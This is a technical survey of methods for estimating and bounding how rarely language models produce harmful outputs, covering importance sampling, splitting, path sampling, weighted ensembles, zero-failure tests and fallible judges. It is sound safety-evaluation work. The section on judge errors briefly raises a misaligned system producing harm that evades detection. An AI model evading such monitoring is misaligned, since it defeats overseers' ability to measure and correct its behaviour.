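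Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. Harm may really be that rare for that wording, though other wordings of the same request gave much higher estimates. The altered model may instead have produced only harmful responses that the original would hardly ever write and missed more common ones, which would also yield a tiny estimate. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases with any feasible reference run.

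Angell and colleagues also tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination, faults that arise from harmless questions. They used 20 leading questions for each fault and a language model as judge. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault. Building the proposal distribution requires access to the model's internals, so most outside testers of commercial models cannot use the method.

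### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, choosing ones for which they could compute reference probabilities another way. Their main event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a response. The model assigns that token a probability at every position, even when it picks a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of p from each response. If the token has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 positions, a single response gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹ even if the token never appears. The reference probabilities had relative errors of about 1 percent even for the rarest events.

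The proposal, Iterative Unalignment, is a copy of the model with adjusted parameters. Training increases a surrogate for the event, a signal that changes smoothly even before the event has occurred, and penalises departures from the original model. When the event is a single token, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability across the response. On token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

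Despite that efficiency, individual estimates still had large errors. For GPT-2 and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, Yang and colleagues used 128 draws per estimate. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so for a typical event, 19 estimates in 20 fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. This is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a fivefold improvement from safety training.

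A token's probability is an almost ideal surrogate, but catastrophic behaviour rarely has a surrogate that good. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition for the behaviour instead. For example, if the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, a proposal trained to issue delete commands would produce many failed attempts without the permissions. These would waste samples but not spoil the estimate. A surrogate that ignored one route to the deletion would be worse, because the proposal could miss that route. In preliminary experiments, the method still worked with surrogates that were too broad, though the error grew with the mismatch between surrogate and event.

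### Rare failures caused by the input

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first posed the problem for language models. In their setup, the model always picks its most probable next token, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a chosen target token when inputs are drawn from a specified distribution. They proposed this as an alternative to adversarial training, in which developers find an input that causes bad behaviour and train the model on it. An estimate would cover the total probability of all such inputs, including those that nobody has found.

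Researchers have compared two approaches to estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the output. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would lead to the output.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also looks for rare failures across inputs, here the questions in benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. Its sampler learns to pick questions on which a model is likely to fail, and the paper reports relative standard errors of about 1 percent for failure rates between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. Plain sampling would need about a hundred million questions to measure a 0.01 percent rate that precisely. The sampler can learn from failures this frequent, but one-in-a-million failures would be too rare.

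### Nine steps of one tenth

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, the same idea that Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC uses for training. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, can be estimated as the product of nine conditional probabilities of 0.1. With 1,000 particles at each step, the squared relative error of one factor is 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the nine errors are independent, their squares add up to 0.081, which gives a relative error of about 28 percent from 9,000 draws. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion draws for the same relative error.

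The calculation assumes that the 1,000 particles at each step are independent draws from the responses above the previous threshold. In practice, most are altered copies of the 100 that passed it. If the copies differ so little from the originals that the 1,000 particles give only as much information as 100 independent ones, the relative error rises from 28 to 90 percent.

Poor mixing can also hide a whole kind of harm. Suppose that half of the harmful probability comes from instructions written as computer code, and that at the third step only one particle in 10,000 is on its way to such an output. A population of 1,000 will contain no such particle about 90 percent of the time. If later alterations cannot turn plain English into code, those runs all give about half the true p. The method is still unbiased, because the other 10 percent of runs give about 5.5 times the true p on average.

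The other requirement is a graded score with enough levels for nine steps. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, Parulekar and Liu return to Wu and Hilton's setting, which has a continuous score. The score is the margin by which the model scores the target token above the best alternative, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. Their sampler alters the final internal activations instead of the text, so it can make small changes in any direction. But the altered activations follow a distribution fitted to real ones, so even a perfect run estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tail.

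The tests covered 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ on three small models, with one, two and four layers. The reference values came from Wu and Hilton's runs of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs for each of eight input distributions. Even in a run that large, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Extrapolation never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave estimates that were closer to the reference values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

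### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Which of these methods is best depends on how the evaluation penalises errors. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the penalty that Parulekar and Liu propose is

penalty = ∫ from p to e of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The exponent α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its best estimate. The table gives the penalty for tenfold errors when ε is negligible, rescaled so that it does not depend on p.

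| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

At α = 1.5, splitting outperformed the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. At α = 2, extrapolation performed best because its errors were mostly overestimates. The α = 2 ranking is probably more relevant for catastrophic harms, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

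Squared error is particularly misleading because an estimator that always returned zero would have a penalty of only 0.5, far lower than the penalty for one that was ten times too high. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with a token whose probability was about 10⁻¹⁰. Their estimates for this token were the worst of all, mostly far too low, yet it showed the largest improvement over plain sampling when measured by squared error. They therefore report the 95th percentile of the error in orders of magnitude.

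### Splitting through an ordinary interface

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models accessible only through prompts and responses. Its method, RareTrap, estimates how often a random prompt produces a response that exceeds a length limit or repeats itself almost endlessly. Both faults waste computation, and both can naturally be scored by degree.

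To make small changes to a prompt possible, RareTrap represents each prompt as a point in a 200-dimensional space. A fixed rule turns the point into 40 tokens by choosing the nearest entries in a small model's table of token embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for tokens. Moving the point slightly changes some of the tokens. The procedure is then:

1. Draw 200 random prompts. If at least 20 cross the limit, report their share and stop. The relative error at that boundary is about 21 percent.
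2. Otherwise, extend the sample to 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
3. Alter these to obtain 900 more prompts that score at least as high as the lowest of the 100.
4. Repeat the selection and alteration until at least a tenth of the prompts cross the limit.

At its high reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded 20,000 tokens on an estimated 0.034 percent of prompts. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in the same number. GPT-5.4 exceeded the threshold on an estimated 1.3 percent of prompts, based on 1,900 evaluations. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up the entire token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

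Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95 percent confidence interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only within the range of these comparisons, and none of their published estimates is below 10⁻⁴. The method has therefore not yet been shown to work at the rarities where splitting would save the most computation.

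The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how often the faults occur in deployment. Replacing the small model that supplies the embeddings changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude, so the estimate for Claude describes the model and the filter together.

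Even with response length as the score, the successive thresholds for OLMo-3-7B were unevenly spaced, at 479, 992 and 20,000 tokens. Many responses that passed about 1,000 tokens ran on to the limit. Splitting still worked because more than a third of the last group reached it. If only one response in 100,000 had done so, that step would have been as hard as plain sampling at p = 10⁻⁵. The same difficulty arises when the score rises little before a harm occurs.

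### Path sampling

Path sampling, which chemists and physicists developed to study rare changes in molecules, works by repeatedly editing one response. Dorman and colleagues start with a complete response, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. For responses of fixed length, the model's own probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, and the sampler keeps the new version with probability

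min(1, e^(b × (new score − old score)))

If b is 1, the sampler always accepts an edit that raises the score, and accepts an edit that lowers it by two points 14 percent of the time. After enough edits, responses appear in proportion to their base-model probability times e^(b × score). A larger b reaches further into the tail. Runs with different values of b produce overlapping ranges of scores, and a standard technique from physics combines the runs into one estimate of how scores are distributed under the base model.

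Dorman and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, scoring the text by how difficult it is to read. They compared 4.2 million plain samples with a path-sampling run that generated about the same number of tokens, more than 400 million. The plain sample had few or no responses in the tails. Path sampling covered the tails, estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, and gave much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates. They calculated that doing the same for Google's Gemini would use about a second of its worldwide processing.

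An estimate can have a narrow interval and still be inaccurate if the chain of edits is too short for its results to stop depending on where it started. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later applied the method to events with known probabilities and got no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the small edits, which rarely move the sampler from one isolated kind of response to another.

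The outputs with extreme scores may also not be the kind the researcher was looking for. The least readable stories were often highly repetitive, and one repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. If the score came from a harm classifier, the extreme responses might likewise be nonsense that the classifier scores as harmful. Dorman and colleagues say the method needs a smoothly varying substitute score for behaviours whose score is zero for almost all outputs.

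This form of path sampling needs only the model's responses, not its token probabilities. However, the interface must let the user supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue.

### Weighted ensembles

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted another method from molecular simulation, the weighted ensemble. It generates many partial responses in parallel and samples every token from the base model, so there is no proposal distribution to train. At each checkpoint, the sampler sorts the partial responses into bins by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies responses in thinly populated bins and merges those in crowded bins, so that each occupied bin holds about the same number. The total weight of each bin stays the same.

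Suppose there are eight partial responses, each with a weight of 1/8. At the first checkpoint, seven are calm and one is rude. The table gives the number of responses in each bin multiplied by the weight of each response.

| | Calm | Rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1, before | 7 × 1/8 | 1 × 1/8 | |
| Checkpoint 1, after | 4 × 7/32 | 4 × 1/32 | |
| Checkpoint 2, before | 4 × 7/32 | 3 × 1/32 | 1 × 1/32 |
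| Checkpoint 2, after | 3 × 7/24 | 3 × 1/32 | 2 × 1/64 |

If one of the two threatening responses is harmful and no other response is, the estimate of p is 1/64, or 1.6 percent. With eight plain draws, the smallest estimate above zero is 12.5 percent.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, because the sampler chooses which partial responses in a bin to copy in proportion to their weights, and each therefore keeps its weight on average. The bins affect only how much the estimates vary. Ideally, all the partial responses in a bin have the same probability v of ending in harm. Harm scores are not very informative early in a response, so Liu and colleagues first group partial responses by the model's internal representations and switch to the harm score later.

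They compared the method with Zhao and colleagues' twisted SMC and with Angell and colleagues' less safe proposals. The first task was the toxic-story prompt, for which p is about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and they did 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The row for plain sampling is calculated from the formula at the start, and the last two columns are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Hit rate | ESS | Runs returning zero | Average estimate | Spread between runs |
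|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.001% | 0.2 | 84% | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Twisted SMC | 44.7% | 732 | 12.5% | 1.37 | 4.3 |
| Less safe proposal | 45.0% | 747 | 10.9% | 1.67 | 3.7 |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 97.3% | 751 | 5.9% | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Weighted ensemble, representations first | 76.7% | 752 | 2.9% | 1.29 | 2.0 |

The last method has the fewest zeros and the smallest spread. Its average differs from the reference value by 4 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for twisted SMC. That difference means little, because the reference value is based on 13 hits in about a million plain draws and has a relative error of 28 percent. With 40 runs, the averages are also uncertain by a quarter of p or more.

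The spread is more informative, and it is discouraging for all the methods. Liu and colleagues calculate that the best weighted ensemble in the table needs about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, a gain of 2.16. They calculate gains of 0.47 for twisted SMC and 0.62 for the less safe proposal, so both would need more samples than plain sampling. An ESS of 752 would normally suggest an error of about 4 percent, but the spread of the best method is about one and a half times p. A likely reason is that a run's thousands of harmful samples descend from very few beginnings, which the ESS does not account for.

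A few very high estimates can dominate the spread, which makes it a harsh measure here. Someone with time for only one run would still learn more from a method that rarely returns zero than from plain sampling, which returns zero five times out of six.

The second comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per method. The reference values came from 10,000 plain draws. The table's weighted ensemble is the version that uses representations first. The rows for plain sampling are again calculated.

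| | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value of p | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.25% |
| Hit rate, twisted SMC | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Hit rate, weighted ensemble | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| ESS, twisted SMC | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| ESS, weighted ensemble | 5.9 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| ESS, plain sampling | 27 | 39 | 2.6 |
| Error of average, twisted SMC | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| Error of average, less safe proposal | 31% | 44% | 129% |
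| Error of average, weighted ensemble | 14% | 16% | 26% |
| Typical error of average, plain sampling | 9% | 7% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble had the smallest error of the three special methods on every task, including illegal goods, where all five runs of twisted SMC returned zero. But plain sampling with the same budget would probably have matched it on illegal goods and beaten it on the other two. Harmful outputs were common enough on these tasks for plain sampling to work well, so the comparison ranks the special methods but doesn't show that any of them is worth using there. Nobody has published such a comparison for a large safety-trained model with p near one in a million, where a better method would matter most.

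### When the definition of harm changes

Safety policies change, and a developer may later want to count responses that the original definition left out. Liu and colleagues tested this by setting up each method to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowering the threshold to 3 and reusing the same samples. The reference value of p rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

The average estimates from twisted SMC and the less safe proposal were within 8 percent of the reference under the original definition, but both were about 60 percent too low under the wider one. The three weighted ensembles that used representations first were within about 2 percent, and the version that used only the harm score was 14 percent too high.

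A proposal aimed at the most toxic stories seldom produces mildly toxic ones. If it gives them a probability above zero, the estimate is still unbiased in theory, but it depends on rare samples with very large weights. An ideal proposal for the old definition would never produce mildly toxic stories, so no number of samples could correct the estimate. A weighted ensemble doesn't rule these stories out, because all its text comes from the base model.

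However, lowering a threshold is a mild change, because the newly included stories resemble those the sampler was already designed to find. A new kind of harm might begin in text that counted as calm under the old bins. In the example with eight responses, the sampler ended with three responses to represent seven eighths of the probability, so it would cover such a harm less well than eight plain draws.

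## What it costs to verify that a rare output has become rarer

A developer who has trained a harm away or filtered it out needs to show that p is now below some limit, which is slightly different from estimating p. The simplest evidence is a long run of outputs with no harmful ones.

The chance that n independent outputs include no harmful one is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. A test without a single harmful output therefore supports the claim

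p < 3/n, at 95 percent confidence

The confidence level means that a model with a larger p would have passed less than 5 percent of the time. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per output and converts the total into ChatGPT traffic at the rate OpenAI reported in 2025.

| Claim | Harmless outputs needed | Tokens | Equivalent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |
| p < 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹² | 29 hours |
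| p < 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁹ | 7.5 × 10¹² | 3 days |
| p < 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 330 years |

A service that produces 2.5 billion responses a day would need to meet the second-to-last limit to average one harmful response a day, and the last limit to have a 99 percent chance of a year without any. More generally, keeping the expected number of harmful outputs below one over a deployment of V outputs requires p < 1/V, and showing this takes 3V test outputs, three times as many as the deployment itself produces.

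A company that serves this much traffic could afford the first two tests, at least once. But an agent may use 100,000 tokens on a task, which multiplies the token counts by 100. If the tester draws a new prompt for every output, 30 million outputs bound the average p over that distribution of prompts. Bounding p separately for each of the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used would take 9.4 billion outputs.

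### Good models that fail the test

A test can go wrong by accepting a bad system or by rejecting a good one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), discuss both errors for software such as flight controls, and note that reducing them generally takes more testing and more observed failures. The zero-failure rule controls only the first error. With 30 million outputs, a model whose p is 5 × 10⁻⁸, half the limit, produces at least one harmful output and fails the test 78 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a model needs a p of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ (np of about 0.051), nearly 60 times below the limit.

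Allowing a few harmful outputs makes the test fairer, but also longer. For the claim that p is below 10⁻⁷, the Poisson distribution gives these figures:

| Harmful outputs allowed | Outputs needed | p at which a model passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 7.8 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The tester must choose the allowance in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the count looks acceptable will pass bad models more than 5 percent of the time.

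Showing that a harmful output has become rarer takes fewer draws than showing that it has become much rarer. Suppose a developer draws equally many outputs from the old and new models and finds five harmful ones, all from the old model. If the two rates were equal, the chance that all five would come from the old model would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. At an old rate of one in a million, finding five harmful outputs takes about five million draws from each model. Showing that the rate has fallen at least tenfold takes 32 harmful outputs from the old model and none from the new one, or about 32 million draws from each.

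### When the judge errs

These calculations assume a perfect judge. A judge with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about 30,000 of 30 million outputs. It would correctly flag only 30 if p is 10⁻⁶, and three if p is 10⁻⁷. Every model would fail a test that counted flags as failures, so people have to review the flags. At a minute per flag, the review takes 500 hours. For the 10⁻⁹ claim, it takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

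The tester cannot avoid the review by subtracting the expected number of false alarms. Even if the tester knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the number of false flags would vary by about 170 from one test to the next, too much for three real ones to be noticeable. To detect a p of 10⁻⁷ despite this variation even half the time, the test would need about 270 billion outputs, 9,000 times as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

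Misses are worse, because no review of flags can reveal them. A test with miss rate m bounds only p × (1 − m), the probability of harm that the judge can catch, so the claim weakens to

p < 3 / (n × (1 − m))

A known miss rate of 5 percent adds only 5 percent to the number of outputs. But the judge's miss rate, m, has to be measured on the tested model's own harmful outputs. By the same rule of three, showing that m is below 5 percent takes 60 such outputs without a miss. At p = 10⁻⁷, collecting them takes about 600 million draws, 20 times the size of the test, and someone has to find them without relying on the judge. If the judge misses an entire kind of harm, the test provides no evidence about that kind, however many outputs it includes. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.

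Safety engineers have run into the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier work on ultra-reliable software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They observe that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about other parts of the test then matter more, such as whether the test oracle, which decides if an output is correct, is completely trustworthy.

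### A lower bound but no upper bound

Importance sampling finds harmful outputs in far fewer draws, so it can give a lower bound on their probability p from a small sample. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds a times its average with probability at most 1/a. An unbiased importance-sampling estimate is nonnegative and has an average of p, so it exceeds 20p at most 5 percent of the time. The estimate divided by 20 is therefore a lower bound on p with 95 percent confidence.

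*Studies in Lower Bounding Probabilities of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (2012) describes a way to get the same confidence with a smaller divisor. Dividing the smallest of k independent estimates by a gives a lower bound on p with confidence 1 − 1/aᵏ. For example, half of the smallest of five estimates is below p with 97 percent confidence. The drawback is that the smallest estimate tends to shrink as k grows, unless the estimates vary little.

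Safety requires an upper bound on the output's probability, and Markov's inequality does not provide one. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) explains why upper bounds are harder to obtain for a closely related quantity, the marginal likelihood. A lower bound only requires finding regions that hold a lot of probability, whereas an upper bound requires showing that there is no probability anywhere else.

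Suppose the harmful set has a familiar region with probability 10⁻⁶ and a hidden region with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so its total probability p is 10⁻⁵. A proposal lands in the familiar region on nearly every draw, with a weight of about 10⁻⁶, and in the hidden region once in 100,000 draws. The estimate averaged over all runs is exactly p, but a run of 1,000 draws misses the hidden region 99 percent of the time and gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of p. In the other 1 percent of runs, a single response with a weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, or 90 times p.

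As with the dangerous instructions written as code, a typical run shows no sign of the error. The weights are all equal, so the estimated standard error is close to zero. *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Undirected Graphical Models* points out that the square root of the average squared weight is, in theory, an upper bound on the quantity being estimated. In the example, the true root is about 0.0028, which is above p, but a run that misses the hidden region gives a root of 10⁻⁶. The 2017 paper warns that sampled estimates tend to be too low when the proposal starts far from the target.

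Agreement between methods is not a safe check either. Grosse and colleagues mention cases in which seemingly very different algorithms gave nearly the same estimate with high confidence, but all were far from the true value.

Plain sampling would do no better at finding the hidden region, since 1,000 draws from the base model also miss it 99 percent of the time. But if all 1,000 draws are harmless, the zero-failure rule supports only p < 0.003, which is true, whereas the importance-sampling run seems to support a false limit near 10⁻⁶.

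### Mixing in the base model

The zero-failure rule works for plain sampling because every harmful response has a weight of exactly 1, so no small group of unseen responses can carry enormous weights. Importance sampling can gain a similar cap through defensive mixing. Before each response, the sampler picks the base model with probability c and the unsafe proposal otherwise, then draws the whole response from its choice. If the base model gives a response probability P(x) and the unsafe proposal gives it u(x), its weight is

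P(x) / (c × P(x) + (1 − c) × u(x)) ≤ 1/c

With c = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2, even for a response that the unsafe proposal would never produce. A run without harmful responses then supports p < 3/(c × n). If the run includes harmful responses with small weights, the upper limit on p is somewhat higher.

This upper bound is sound, but it takes at least as many draws as plain sampling. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁷ takes 60 million draws with c = 0.5 and 33 million with c = 0.9, compared with 30 million from the base model alone. If the unsafe proposal never visits some region, only the draws from the base model can reach it, and those draws amount to an ordinary zero-failure test. The draws from the proposal can still show quickly that a model is unsafe, and the variance of the combined estimate is never more than 1/c times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws.

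Mixing at every token gives no such guarantee. Angell and colleagues state that blending the two models' token probabilities reduces the variance of the estimate and keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence finite, but neither property usefully caps the weights. The token ratios multiply, so an equal blend caps the weight of a 100-token response only at 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the unsafe model gives every token of a response almost no probability, the blend produces that response about 2¹⁰⁰ times less often than the base model does, whereas mixing once per response would produce it half as often as the base model does.

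Their option of switching to the original model after a set number of tokens limits how large the weights can get. With an equal blend and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024. But establishing an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ using that cap would take about 31 billion draws, a thousand times as many as plain sampling. A tester who already computes both models' probabilities can get a much lower cap by drawing a share of the responses entirely from the original model.

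Without a useful cap on the weights, an estimate of zero provides no upper bound on p, whereas even 1,000 plain draws with no harmful output would show that p is below 0.003. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of exactly 0.0 for one request to Qwen2.5-7B.

### Bounds from both sides

Grosse and colleagues' method gets an upper bound on p from a sampler, but it requires an exact sample from the target distribution. Running the sampler in reverse from that sample gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p instead of p. By Markov's inequality, this estimate is unlikely to be many times larger than 1/p, so its reciprocal is unlikely to be many times smaller than p. Running the sampler in both directions brackets p.

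Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to sequential Monte Carlo for language models. For the lower bound, they run the sampler as usual and average the logarithms of its estimates. For the upper bound, they place one exact target sample among the particles and keep it through every resampling step, while the other particles evolve as usual. The average logarithm of the resulting estimates is at least log p. Both bounds approach log p as the number of particles grows, and a small gap between them shows that the sampler's output distribution is close to the target.

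In the example with a hidden region, an exact sample from the harmful target has a 90 percent chance of landing in that region. If it does, and the tester adds it to 999 draws from the proposal, its weight of 0.9 raises the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, which clearly shows that the proposal is missing something. The other 10 percent of the time, the exact sample lands in the familiar region, and the supposed upper estimate is also 10⁻⁶. Repeating the procedure with a second, independent exact sample reduces the chance of missing the hidden region both times to 1 percent.

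The exact sample is hard to get. Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling for toxic stories from a small model, which could take hundreds of thousands of draws. At p = 10⁻⁷, it would take ten million on average. These draws also test the model directly, so if 30 million yield nothing harmful, the zero-failure rule gives the desired bound without an exact sample.

A harmful response from a red team cannot replace an exact sample. Grosse and colleagues warn that with approximate samples the supposed upper bound can fall below the true value, because the sampler may have missed an important region. In their own experiments, they got exact samples with no extra work by simulating the data, drawing the hidden variables first and then generating the observations from them. Doing the same for harm would mean drawing a response and then labeling it with the judge. At p = 10⁻⁶, an average of 999,999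 draws in a million would be exact samples from the harmless target, and only one would be from the harmful target.

Two-sided bounds are therefore most useful for checking a sampler on harms common enough to yield exact samples. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the twisted proposal gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the base model did. This is good evidence that the sampler covered that harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the sampler would cover a rarer one.

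### What engineers learned from ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, when aircraft and nuclear plants began to rely on computers. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system required to have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish such reliability.

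Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a month, with tests lasting a tenth of a second each, would need only 16 days of testing. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once. But they add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. A heavily used service also resembles a fast system, since it can produce as many outputs in a day as a long test does.

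Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a failure-free test implies about the future. They take a Bayesian approach, which combines the test result with the observer's earlier beliefs. For an observer with no useful earlier beliefs, the formula carries over to outputs as follows:

chance that the next k outputs are harmless = n / (n + k)

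After 30 million harmless outputs, the chance that the next 30 million are all harmless is 50 percent. If the model then produces 2.5 billion responses a day, the chance that every response on the first day is harmless is about 1.2 percent.

Strong prior evidence would improve these odds. In the simplest version of the model, prior belief acts like b additional harmless outputs, so n + b replaces n. To expect even odds of a billion harmless outputs after testing 30 million, an observer must start with a belief equivalent to 970 million harmless outputs, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

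A developer might try to justify such a belief with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. After ten successes, there is still an 8 percent chance that the next product misses its target. Applying this to language models assumes that someone has verified the earlier successes and that the new model resembles the old ones. A good record and a clean test together give more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude the improvement is not dramatic.

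Finding and fixing failures one by one has diminishing returns. After 40 failures in a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Common faults appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. If the same holds for models, a developer who retrains after finding a harmful output cannot simply count earlier harmless outputs as evidence about the retrained model.

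Another argument relies on redundancy. If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million and the system takes a majority vote, independent errors would make the system fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify independence at this level. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Such experiments can refute independence but can't confirm it for failures too rare to observe.

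The objection applies to a filter made of two judges. Suppose the base model's p is 10⁻⁴ and each judge misses 1 percent of harmful responses. If their errors are independent, the probability that a draw is harmful and gets past both is 10⁻⁸. Verifying each judge separately takes about 300 harmful responses, or three million draws. Verifying the pair without assuming independence takes 30,000 harmful responses, none of which gets past both judges, or 300 million draws. A zero-failure test of the whole system would need the same number of draws for a limit of 10⁻⁸, so testing the judges separately saves no draws unless someone can justify the assumption about how their errors are related.

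Formal proof avoids statistics, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof may contain errors and that it applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, which may not match reality. In 2011, they added that good development practices are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence that its failure rate is below some small number. An argument that a program has no faults could work for a simple rule-based filter, but not for a language model that gives every token a positive probability, because such a model can produce any harmful text.

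Littlewood and Strigini disagree with practitioners who saw no reason to demand numbers because measurement was impossible. They argue that a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful to the people who bear the risk. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that later writers attributed to them. What a developer can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

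As a practical alternative, they propose designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear industry guidance that barred safety analyses from assuming a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler likewise argue for systems with few interacting components and simple relationships between their failures. For a language model that controls equipment, this could mean a mechanical limit that works regardless of what text the model produces. Engineers can test such a limit without estimating p, but it offers no protection when the text itself is the harm.

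## Changed inputs, retries and interacting agents

Even a flawless test bounds p only for the prompts and conditions the tester used. Eshra and colleagues reflect this by defining a tail probability for a model and a distribution of prompts together. Users phrase requests in their own way and try again when an answer disappoints them, and agents read one another's output. Any of this can raise the rate of harm even if the model does not change.

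Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and also tested how much the wording of a request matters. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. The last two columns cover only 100 of the requests and three of the models.

| Model | Most probable answer | 10,000 draws | 100 draws, original wording | 100 draws, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
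| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 5% | 31% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | | |

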